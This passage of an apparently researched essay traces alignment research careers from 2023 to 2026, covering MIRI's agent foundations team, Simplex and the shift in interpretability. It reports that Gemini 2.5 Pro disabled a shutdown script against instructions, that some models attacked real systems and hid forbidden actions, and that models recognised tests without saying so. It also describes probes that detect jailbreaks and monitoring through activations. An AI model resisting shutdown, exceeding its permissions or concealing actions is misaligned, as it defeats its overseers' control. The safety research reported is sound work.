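This supplied the causal test that the 2024 experiments lacked, but Balcells and colleagues chose processes with little randomness and distinctive geometry. The linear maps also did surprisingly well on most sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before it, so a high R² alone is not decisive. A belief also includes the next-letter probabilities, which might account for much of the effect on predictions. The experiments show that large models can track hidden states when a prompt requires it, but it is still unknown how much of their ordinary work with language relies on the same geometry.

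### Two academics and a rich foundation

Riechers had studied computational mechanics under Jim Crutchfield, the field's leading figure, at the University of California, Davis, then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. He told Filan that in about 2016 Crutchfield's group considered neural networks unprincipled. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had also written to Murfet about singular learning theory, later told Riechers that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought this sounded crazy but kept talking to him.

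Shai was a neuroscientist who trained rats and recorded their brain activity. ChatGPT's release upset Shai's ideas about what intelligence requires, because the transformer seemed too simple to produce ChatGPT's behaviour. Shai had long admired computational mechanics but hadn't found a use for it in neuroscience. Riechers became a MATS scholar at the beginning of 2024, and Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate. Riechers turned down a tenure-track post in theoretical physics to work on Simplex.

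In a 2024 funding proposal, Simplex said it had two people and wanted money to hire two research scientists and two engineers for a year. It had received a first donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and commitments of $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It later gained a much larger supporter, the Astera Institute, a private foundation in California. Simplex was an Astera grantee by August 2025, according to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025). In *AI Safety*, Astera describes Simplex as its largest effort to make AI safer through a better scientific understanding of intelligence.

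The February 2026 paper on factored representations has seven authors affiliated with Simplex. The next month, Simplex advertised a job in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, that paid $140,000 to $200,000 a year (*Research Scientist*, 2026). It was also hiring a senior scientist, and it had a second team in London and another team looking for where Simplex's own theory fails. New staff would be employees of Astera, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion. These jobs were more secure than the hourly contracts Timaeus had offered two months earlier.

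Simplex wanted people who could do rigorous mathematics and work with real models, and who knew at least one field, such as physics, mathematics or neuroscience, in depth. A doctorate was typical but not essential. However, Simplex preferred people with extensive machine learning experience and some interpretability experience, which a physicist coming straight from a university would often lack.

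Mentorship programmes gave such people a way to acquire it. For Riechers and Shai's research stream, MATS looks for strength in mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering, and accepts a doctorate in any field as research experience. Mateusz Piotrowski, first author of the paper on attention, was at MATS, as was one of the in-context study's three lead authors. That study also had support from SPAR, another research programme.

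### Physicists' skills and MIRI's questions

Neither founder was a displaced agent foundations researcher. Like Murfet, Riechers was an academic with good prospects whom Gietelink Oldenziel helped to draw in. However, Simplex makes better use of physicists' existing skills than almost any other employer in the field. Part of Riechers's doctoral research used the eigenvalues of the matrices that describe belief updating to calculate how a predictor's uncertainty falls as it sees more data. Simplex's work on attention and in-context learning relies on the same kind of mathematics. A logician's training would be less useful there, and the advertised job was not for someone who wanted only to prove theorems.

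Simplex's questions overlap with MIRI's at one point, the relation between an agent and the world it models. The observer of a Mess3 process predicts by Bayesian updating, as AIXI does, although AIXI spreads its belief over all programs and the observer only over the states of one process. The observer is also in the same position as Alexei with his video game, watching a world that does not contain him. Filan raised a related problem in 2024, that AI systems act on the world as well as predict it. Riechers answered that computational mechanics had some preliminary work on systems with both inputs and outputs, which Simplex did not have time to pursue. Shai hoped that the theory might eventually explain what it means for an agent to contain a model of itself, which is close to the subject of *Embedded Agency*.

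Four researchers outside Simplex, including the former PIBBSS affiliate Fernando Rosas, took a step in this direction in November 2026. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two simple machines so that each one's output was the other's input, and trained a transformer on the record of their interaction. The transformer stored a separate belief about each machine. When the researchers replaced one of these beliefs, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The replacement worked less well for some other pairs of machines.

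Ehrlich and colleagues call the machines agents, but the machines have only memories and rules for responding, with no goals or decisions. They also prove that any pair of interacting data streams can be described as two such agents in a loop, so describing data this way does not show that it came from agents in MIRI's sense. The transformer in the experiment still only observes the loop from outside.

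## The end of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024 and where its members went

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave MIRI at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. It was the best-known team working on agents in MIRI's sense, and it left in the same year that Riechers and Shai founded Simplex. If the newer mathematical programmes were taking in displaced theorists, there should be evidence of it in the later careers of this team's members, some of whom are publicly known.

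### Why MIRI let the team go

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had set up the team and backed it inside the organisation. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time and turned to other priorities. MIRI now wanted governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, and in 2024 it was hiring for that purpose, not for mathematical research on agents. Harlan Stewart, who runs the newsletter, had reported earlier that year that MIRI was expanding its communications staff. It also wanted a new team working on the technical side of AI regulation to grow from two people to between five and eight.

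MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team by changing its focus or through fiscal sponsorship, under which MIRI would have handled donations earmarked for the group while the group ran itself. They decided against both, and the newsletter did not explain why in any detail. A reader objected that a halt is worth having only if somebody uses the extra time, so MIRI should want to sponsor research on the problems it thinks humanity has to solve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He added that he was glad the work existed.

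One of the team's supporters had drafted an open letter against the separation but dropped it after talking to the researchers. Their own organisation could raise money and set its own agenda, which seemed healthier than staying with an employer that expected little from the work. Someone else thought the researchers might now attract funders who disliked MIRI's politics. The supporter was helping the researchers look for a fiscal sponsor, but they had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. An umbrella organisation for individual researchers looked like the most realistic first step.

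### Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant

In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions leading up to the separation, then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had not secured funding, so he opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. One reader promptly took the $500 tier, and others urged him to add more expensive ones.

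Demski did not plan to change subject. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same work, which was mainly research on tiling. An agent tiles if it preserves some property, such as a safety rule, when it gets the chance to modify itself or build a successor. Copying the rule is easy, but the agent also has to trust a new version or successor that is at least as intelligent as itself and whose actions it cannot predict in detail.

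Löb's theorem, which made the agent take the $5 bill, shows why this is hard for an agent that relies on proofs. To approve in general a successor that uses the same proof system, the agent would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. That means proving "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every P, including the false ones, so a consistent agent cannot prove this about such a successor. It can prove it about a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would have a weaker system than the one before.

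Demski wants to find conditions under which such trust is justified, both between AI systems and between people and AI systems. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), he reported two papers for ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. The first treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works and has known effects. The second, which Demski called an incremental improvement, allowed that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, with a probability the agent estimates. This is closer to Emmy's position, since she can't tell in advance which parts of the world her thinking depends on.

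By January 2026, grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and he was asking for money for 2027. He had supervised four people through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and was about to mentor at MATS, which also trains many interpretability researchers. There was some demand for his research, but he was funded for a year or two at a time instead of being hired.

Sam Eisenstat also stayed in theory. His main work since the separation is on condensation, a mathematical account of concepts, and he was still presenting results from it in September 2026. Garrabrant is harder to trace. As of April 2025, the latest post listed under Garrabrant's name on the forum LessWrong was from April 2023. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of the field, lists a paper on causality between levels of abstraction that Garrabrant wrote with Eisenstat and four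 others. It does not identify who has funded Garrabrant's work since 2024.

None of the three is publicly known to have joined an interpretability team, Timaeus or Simplex, so the newer programmes were not a replacement for the people MIRI employed. This is weaker evidence about the much larger number who might have joined MIRI if it had kept hiring, because a new graduate can switch to neural networks more easily than a researcher with ten years of work on decision theory and a reputation there to lose. Demski's case also shows that staying was partly a choice, since his friends and former colleagues advised him to stay.

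Evan Hubinger is the one clear case of an earlier MIRI researcher moving to a laboratory that trains models. He announced the move in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), more than a year before the team closed, and kept a nominal MIRI affiliation. He went to work on alignment broadly rather than on interpretability. Asked what MIRI should change, he said that it should hire more researchers and that its hiring standard was too high. One case cannot show how common such moves were, but his complaint fits the account of a team that stayed the same size while other employers grew.

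### A month at a whiteboard

AFFINE, the network meant to house the former team, did not become their employer. By 2026, AFFINE was the name of a month-long residential seminar on alignment theory, with 30 participants and 19 mentors, some of whom came only briefly. The mentors included Demski, a former member of the team, and Vanessa Kosoy.

According to AFFINE, programmes that last a few months push newcomers towards problems they can finish in that time. Someone who has to show results that soon will work within an existing framework, even if it leaves out what matters. The organisers therefore asked for no papers or results. Participants did not believe this at first and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on problems where they could make much headway in a month.

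The organisers also had a newer reason for training people this way, which was that AI models were becoming very good at well-specified technical problems. Demski reported that Claude 4.8 had crossed a threshold for him, and that he then felt he could just keep making progress. If models can do this work, people who can identify the right problems and specify them become more valuable. That would favour the kind of theorist MIRI used to employ, unless models also learn to choose good problems.

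Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. Such scores, a month after a pleasant retreat, are weak evidence that the seminar will lead to better research, and the organisers said the numbers didn't matter. Some participants worked on policy or communication and did not want to become researchers. On the funding site Manifund, AFFINE said it had scheduled a second seminar for January and hoped to add a longer fellowship and, eventually, a hub that would support several research organisations. For now, it offers training in agent foundations but very little paid work.

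Dovetail, a small research group led by Alex Altair, has also kept working on agent foundations. Groups of this size can support a few theorists, but a student choosing a career in 2026 could not count on joining one.

### Whether a network can answer questions about agents

Theorists had an intellectual reason to stay in the field. In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so its theory need not rest on experiments with any particular material. Sorting is a simpler example. A clerk with index cards can use the same sorting method as a computer chip, and a theory of sorting doesn't have to mention cards or voltages. Altair admits that agency is harder because researchers have not settled which mathematical objects to study.

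Nanda and colleagues could recognise how a network adds modulo 113 because mathematicians already knew what addition and rotation are. A researcher looking for a goal inside a large model has no comparable definition to match against. The model may contain something that predicts its choices in familiar situations, but whether that thing is a goal depends on how the model would behave after it learned more or changed itself. Inspecting the model's current parameters does not settle this, and the next model will have different parameters.

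In the replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*, a widely read essay of December 2024, one critic called agent foundations a "castle in the clouds" and said alignment research became serious only when people began experimenting on real models. The critic complained that theorists assume unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Another commenter answered that mathematicians study infinite limits in every science, including machine learning, where, by a standard theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Agent foundations researchers had themselves tried to do without the strict boundary, and *Embedded Agency* is largely about that attempt.

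A different objection, which is harder to answer, is that people make mistakes in long chains of abstract reasoning, and experiments can expose these mistakes while definitions often cannot. Researchers can discover that a circuit analysis is wrong by deleting the circuit and seeing an effect they didn't predict, but they may work for years with a wrong definition of agency before they notice, if they ever do. The theorists are right that explaining one network is not the same as having a theory of agency, but it doesn't follow that anyone can find such a theory without checking it against networks along the way.

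Interpretability is therefore at most a partial replacement for agent foundations, judged by the questions it tries to answer. It could supply examples for a theory of agency to explain, and it could test a proposed definition of agency, but MIRI's researchers were trying to produce that definition.

### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who had mentored at PIBBSS, prompted this exchange with his essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). In it, he compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He wanted to explain how a field could end up searching where it is easiest without anyone intending it, and he referred readers elsewhere for arguments that the work was useless.

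Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice works on how to make an AI system report what it knows, the problem that ARC's theory team started from. After a few months she understands why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. After the same few months he has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Suppose 50 newcomers start on each kind of problem, and 10% of those on the hard one but 60% of those on the easy one have results when their grants run out. If funders renew only those grants, 30 of the remaining 35 researchers will be working on the easy problem. This happens whether or not the easy problem is the right one, as Wentworth acknowledges.

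Wentworth also thought that newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to begin, turn to something easier, and then find a reason why the easier work is useful. He thought people with more technical knowledge were less likely to do this because they could see a way in. He wanted the field to recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He has only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments he said he valued physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, and researchers usually get started by noticing that a problem resembles one from another field.

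In 2016, MIRI advertised for someone who knew type theory and proof assistants. Wentworth's ideal recruit is closer to the people Simplex and PIBBSS were already looking for, so a revival of the old agent foundations questions on his terms would help physicists more than logicians.

Wentworth had blamed university clubs for filling the field with ordinary undergraduates. MATS disputed this, replying that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its participants in roughly its last four programmes, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Others doubted that theorists know which hard problems need solving. Theorists' lists of these problems differ, and Paul Christiano once published 27 points on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky. If most of these lists are wrong, a stubborn theorist can waste as many years on the wrong hard problem as another researcher does on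 an easy one.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, argued that progress on a hard problem may not look like an attack on its core. His example was language models. Scaling up neural networks turned out to be the way forward, although it had looked like a gimmick and many linguists and computer scientists had dismissed such networks as imitating the surface of language while missing its essence. Gao argued that interpretability could be in the position that GPT-2, an early language model, was in when it appeared in 2019. Wentworth replied that much of the popular work would not survive the changes that a full solution would bring. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he said might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

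That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Wentworth and Gao both thought interpretability might eventually reach the questions studied in agent foundations, but they differed over whether it would do so soon enough. A shortage of time was also why Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on agent foundations, so urgency alone does not support either side.

Kosoy thought that MIRI had made matters worse by in effect declaring defeat, which led many people to conclude that every approach of that kind was hopeless. She considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious attempt at alignment. She thought MIRI had made important progress in the subject, but criticised some of its habits, such as neglecting earlier research. If she is right, the damage extended beyond the loss of a few salaries, because funders and students also took MIRI's verdict as a judgement on the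 subject.

A doctoral student in physics also joined the discussion and asked how to contribute. The student studied field theory and was willing to work for little money, which was just the sort of person Wentworth wanted. One reader suggested the PIBBSS fellowship and others suggested MATS, but nobody could point the student to a job in agent foundations. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, feared that MATS would draw the student into fashionable projects and then into applying for grants to do more of them. He would rather have given such a person $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. MATS defended its mentoring but agreed that new researchers should have longer grants with fewer conditions.

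### Concepts that two minds would share

The two traditions are closest in research on why different minds would divide the world into similar concepts. Interpretability depends on this happening to some extent, since a network that shared no concepts with us would be very hard to explain. Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives conditions under which it would happen.

In *Condensation* (2025), Demski explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Ordinary compression makes a whole file as short as possible, but someone who wants one fact usually has to unpack the whole file. At the desk, a clerk keeps several notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

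Suppose visitors ask whether they can sail from a north port, from a south port, or both. The answer for each port has to include whether there is a storm, which affects both ports, and whether that port's boat is working. The three facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, so each takes one bit to record.

| Arrangement | Bits fetched for north | Bits fetched for south | Bits fetched for both |
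|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook per port | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared storm notebook and one for each boat | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is the best for every combination of questions. It also reaches the minimum that information theory allows, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, which are quantities that help explain the answers but need not be among them. The storm gets its own notebook because both questions depend on it, much as a language has a word for something that matters in many situations.

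Eisenstat proved that if two arrangements both come close to the minimum, their latent variables approximately match. In the example, a clerk who left the storm out of the shared notebook would have to record it in both of the others and fetch four bits for a visitor who asked about both ports. Two minds that organise the same information well should therefore be able to translate between their concepts. In his September 2026 talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) said he was partly motivated by findings from interpretability that different networks learn representations that partly correspond to one another and to human concepts. He wanted to know what makes this possible.

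Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents has a similar aim. If a coin with an unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times and comes up heads 700 times, either half of the tosses is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. For someone who already knows the bias, one half gives no further information about the other. The bias is a natural latent because it can be estimated from many separate parts of the data and accounts for what they have in common. Unlike the theory of natural latents, Eisenstat's theory also covers information that matters to only one question, such as the state of the north boat. Shallow Review groups their work with that of Fernando Rosas, the former PIBBSS affiliate, and with experiments on how similar the representations in different networks are.

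Demski hopes that a theory like condensation will help to define agency and alignment in a way that still applies when an AI system changes its basic concepts. This work passes the questions test, and it suits a probabilist or an information theorist at least as well as the old work suited a logician. Its hoped-for use in interpretability has not yet been shown. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a sceptic accepted that the physical world might well have natural abstractions. But he or she thought it very unlikely that an advanced AI would rely on them enough for people to find its goal and replace it with another. Eisenstat's theorem does not settle that dispute, because it assumes two models that already organise their information well, which a trained network may not do.

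## The interpretability hiring boom and the turn to practical work, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Anthropic expected to hire a few people for its interpretability team and then slow down. Its researchers then used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from a language model. By April 2024, shortly before MIRI's agent foundations team left, Anthropic was offering interpretability engineers $280,000 to $520,000 a year and telling applicants it was more eager than ever to fill the role.

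The theory of superposition had helped create these jobs, but most of the work was software. Anthropic now regarded superposition as primarily an engineering problem and wanted people with significant software engineering experience. Its sample projects included collecting activations at large scale, spreading training across many graphics processors and planning how the systems should handle faults. In a notice from the same month, it also advertised for research scientists in San Francisco, London, New York and Seattle. The team later found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent advances had opened the possibility of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. An employer with that hope has reason to hire quickly and to prefer people who can work on large models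 straight away.

Google DeepMind took a similar approach. Neel Nanda, who had moved there from Anthropic, led a team that spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team tried to reconstruct a model's activations more accurately with fewer features active at a time.

One of their improvements shows how much mathematics this took. Some features were active on more than 10% of tokens and often made no sense to a human reader. The usual penalty adds up how often each feature is active, so it can't tell two features that are each active 10% of the time from a pair active 19% and 1% of the time. The team added a squared term:

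penalty = (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + …) + (p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + …)/p<sub>0</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, and p<sub>0</sub> is the frequency at which the squared term starts to dominate. If p<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, the penalty is now 0.40 for the even pair and 0.56 for the uneven pair. The change removed most of the overactive features and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The idea is neat but simple enough for a second-year student to follow, and the hard part was training the autoencoders.

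### A detector for harmful requests

A better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better understanding. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test with a known right answer. They tried to tell from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak, wording meant to get around the model's refusals.

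The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which gives each prompt a score

s = w·a + b

where a is the list of activations at one point in the model. Training chooses the numbers w and b from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The autoencoder version uses only k of the autoencoder's features:

s = v<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>k</sub>f<sub>k</sub> + b

The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and decoys. A decoy contains harmful text but asks for something harmless. Some training decoys asked the model to count the words in a harmful request, and some test decoys asked it to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

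Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in about 999 of 1,000 pairs. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score on the unfamiliar prompts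 fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe would presumably have relied on this difference without anyone noticing, so part of the probe's success came from data that the autoencoders had helped to clean. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws too.

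Smith and colleagues did not know why the features had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the autoencoders might have missed those concepts. The team also doubted that a model has a single true set of concepts to find, and Sam Eisenstat's work on condensation is about almost the same question. A theorist could have taken the failure as a reason to look for a better definition of a concept.

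DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The decision rested on more than one bad result, since other groups had reported similar failures when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. The team moved on to topics such as models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

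### The simplest method that works

In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues explained the broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Under their new approach, pragmatic interpretability, a project should succeed at a concrete safety task. The researchers choose a long-term goal, such as preventing future models from recognising tests, and then a proxy task they can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new methods only if those fail.

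Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour at all in the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. A five-person team under Jack Lindsey took the difference between the model's activations on two kinds of prompt:

v = a(this is a test) − a(this is a real user)

Researchers subtracted a vector from the model's activations during safety tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite years of work on them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the field's more ambitious work had been useless for this task.

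The method could give misleading results if v also contains something related to misbehaviour, because subtracting v could then cause the misbehaviour that the test detects. The DeepMind team thought this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 but said researchers should check for it.

Another of its examples studied a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

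Nanda still thought autoencoders worked well for generating hypotheses when researchers do not know what they are looking for. He considered probes and subtraction better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind.

The new standards were awkward for theorists. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, though it accepts that some kinds of research need longer. It also wants a stronger justification for work on toy models and very small language models, because the results may be quirks that don't carry over to large ones. The network that adds modulo 113 and the networks that learned to combine card shuffles are all toy models. Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who wrote some of the most algebraic papers of the early period, wrote the new policy with six others.

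The DeepMind team wrote that it would still be delighted if singular learning theory, or anything else equally complex, produced a method that verifiably worked on an important task. The closest attempt so far is probably the 2026 experiment that used susceptibilities to retrain a reward model, but researchers had already reported similar gains on another model using a method that needs much less compute. To meet DeepMind's standard, theorists would have to show that their method can do something the other cannot.

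### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to its whole approach to choosing projects. The commenter argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton, for example, could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it, and would have done worse if limited to plans that might prove useful within ten years. The commenter also thought that MIRI and Paul Christiano had at least known what real progress in understanding intelligence would feel like, and that newer researchers might abandon the pursuit of such progress without ever knowing it was possible.

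One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements and that not everyone believes safety depends on a deep theory of intelligence. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven the AI research that created the danger.

Nanda and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They thought undirected research might well produce the most important insights and wanted some of the field to keep doing it. They were arguing about what one more researcher should do. Interpretability attracts people who enjoy curiosity-driven science, they said, so the field will probably end up with too much of it unless some of them choose other work. This argument is reasonable if the field has too much, but they admitted that they couldn't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

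An interpretability researcher at OpenAI defended the older goal that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The researcher thought fully understanding a network would be like having a debugger, which lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong instead of printing a few values at a time. Such understanding would also be more likely to remain useful when models change. Someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works cannot predict when it will stop working.

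The essay also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. OpenAI's researchers had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because they trained new networks with few connections for the purpose instead of explaining an existing one. Every interpretability method still scores zero on the strictest existing measures, which the researcher took as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress.

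The essay was more encouraging for theorists than DeepMind's. It listed singular learning theory and computational mechanics as possible explanations of, respectively, why models generalise and how they arrange their beliefs. However, it expressed a personal opinion and did not set out any hiring plans.

One critic replied that complete understanding is impossible, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can keep in mind. Even to answer one question reliably, researchers would need to argue that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Heuristic arguments like those ARC studies might make an answer more trustworthy without a full proof. The critic had once been more hopeful about this, but when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes it hard to establish what the disabled part was doing.

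Another reader, a mathematician with a background in algebra, asked whether every region of the data could have its own valid explanation even though no single explanation covered the whole network. The staircase in M. C. Escher's print *Ascending and Descending* shows the same problem. Each flight goes up, but the stairs form a closed loop, so no set of heights fits all of them. Mathematicians use sheaves and cohomology to study when local pieces fit together and what prevents it, and the reader was trying to apply these tools to networks. This question about what an explanation is would easily pass the skills test, but it seems unlikely to survive a two-week check.

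### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic's job notices show no sign that demand for interpretability researchers was falling. In January 2026 the company was offering research scientists $315,000 to $560,000. By the spring, according to one job board, it had raised the range to $350,000 to $850,000, and another board still listed the vacancy in July. In the January notice, Anthropic still required every team member to write code and still preferred applicants who had already done some interpretability. It now limited the job to San Francisco, with remote work only for exceptional candidates.

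The lowest salary in the January range was $115,000 more than the highest that Simplex or Timaeus advertised that spring, so a mathematician who could also program well gave up a lot of money by choosing one of these more theoretical employers.

These notices are a poor guide to the number of jobs, since a company can use one standing advertisement to hire one person or 20, and higher advertised pay may reflect rising salaries across the whole company. But they show that Anthropic kept recruiting while the work changed. DeepMind does not seem to have cut staff when it changed direction. Six of the eight people who reported the autoencoder results in March 2025 also signed the December statement, and one of the two new signatories was Josh Engels, who had co-written the other negative study of autoencoders.

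Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. The January advertisement had still presented a full mechanistic understanding as the overall goal, so either the advertisement was out of date or most of the change came after it.

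Lindsey gave two reasons, which had little to do with the failures of autoencoders. The first was that AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to work out why. The second was that models were getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic had found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Inspecting a model's activations becomes more important if its words reveal less. So demand for interpretability increased, but it was demand for investigators who could explain a particular incident soon after it happened.

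MIRI's leaders had also turned away from agent foundations because time was short. Anthropic gave lower priority to the part of its programme that was most like pure science.

### The mathematics that remained

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's newer tools, in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together, rewarding them for an accurate reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder has the same overall structure, but its middle stage is a list of features instead of ordinary sentences.

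During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so in principle the two copies could use wording that helps them rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. Anthropic's researchers therefore checked the audit findings with other methods.

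Building such a tool requires skill in reinforcement learning and careful experiments, but almost no theorems. The paper's 20 authors still included Josh Batson, the team's mathematician turned biologist, and Evan Hubinger, formerly of MIRI. Hubinger leads a different team at Anthropic, so he was collaborating rather than making a late move into interpretability. The second author, Subhash Kantamneni, had led the academic study in which simple baselines matched autoencoders. The laboratories had evidently come to value people who could find out whether a method works.

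The team still used some calculus in its Jacobian lens, which shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how small changes in the activations at one layer affect what comes later. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, but some positions give very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a better version in the October edition of *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations into clusters, fits a table to each and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it remains easy to use.

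Anthropic also kept using sparse autoencoders, in a more practical form. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called them valuable for studying worrying behaviour but said that they produce far too much to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 300-token answer gives an investigator 15,000 activations to read. They averaged the model's activations over each whole answer and trained the autoencoder on the averages, which would leave only 50 feature activations to read in this example.

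In one example, a model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features that responded most strongly were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of an answer 77% of the time. However, they picked out a particular answer from ten with only 74% accuracy, against 95% for ordinary features, because averaging removes details such as specific phrases. Anyone might have tried this change of input, and its value came from knowing what an investigator needs.

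### Goodfire and a challenge to superposition

Start-ups also wanted interpretability researchers. Goodfire, one of the best known, employed Nick Cammarata, who had worked at OpenAI. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

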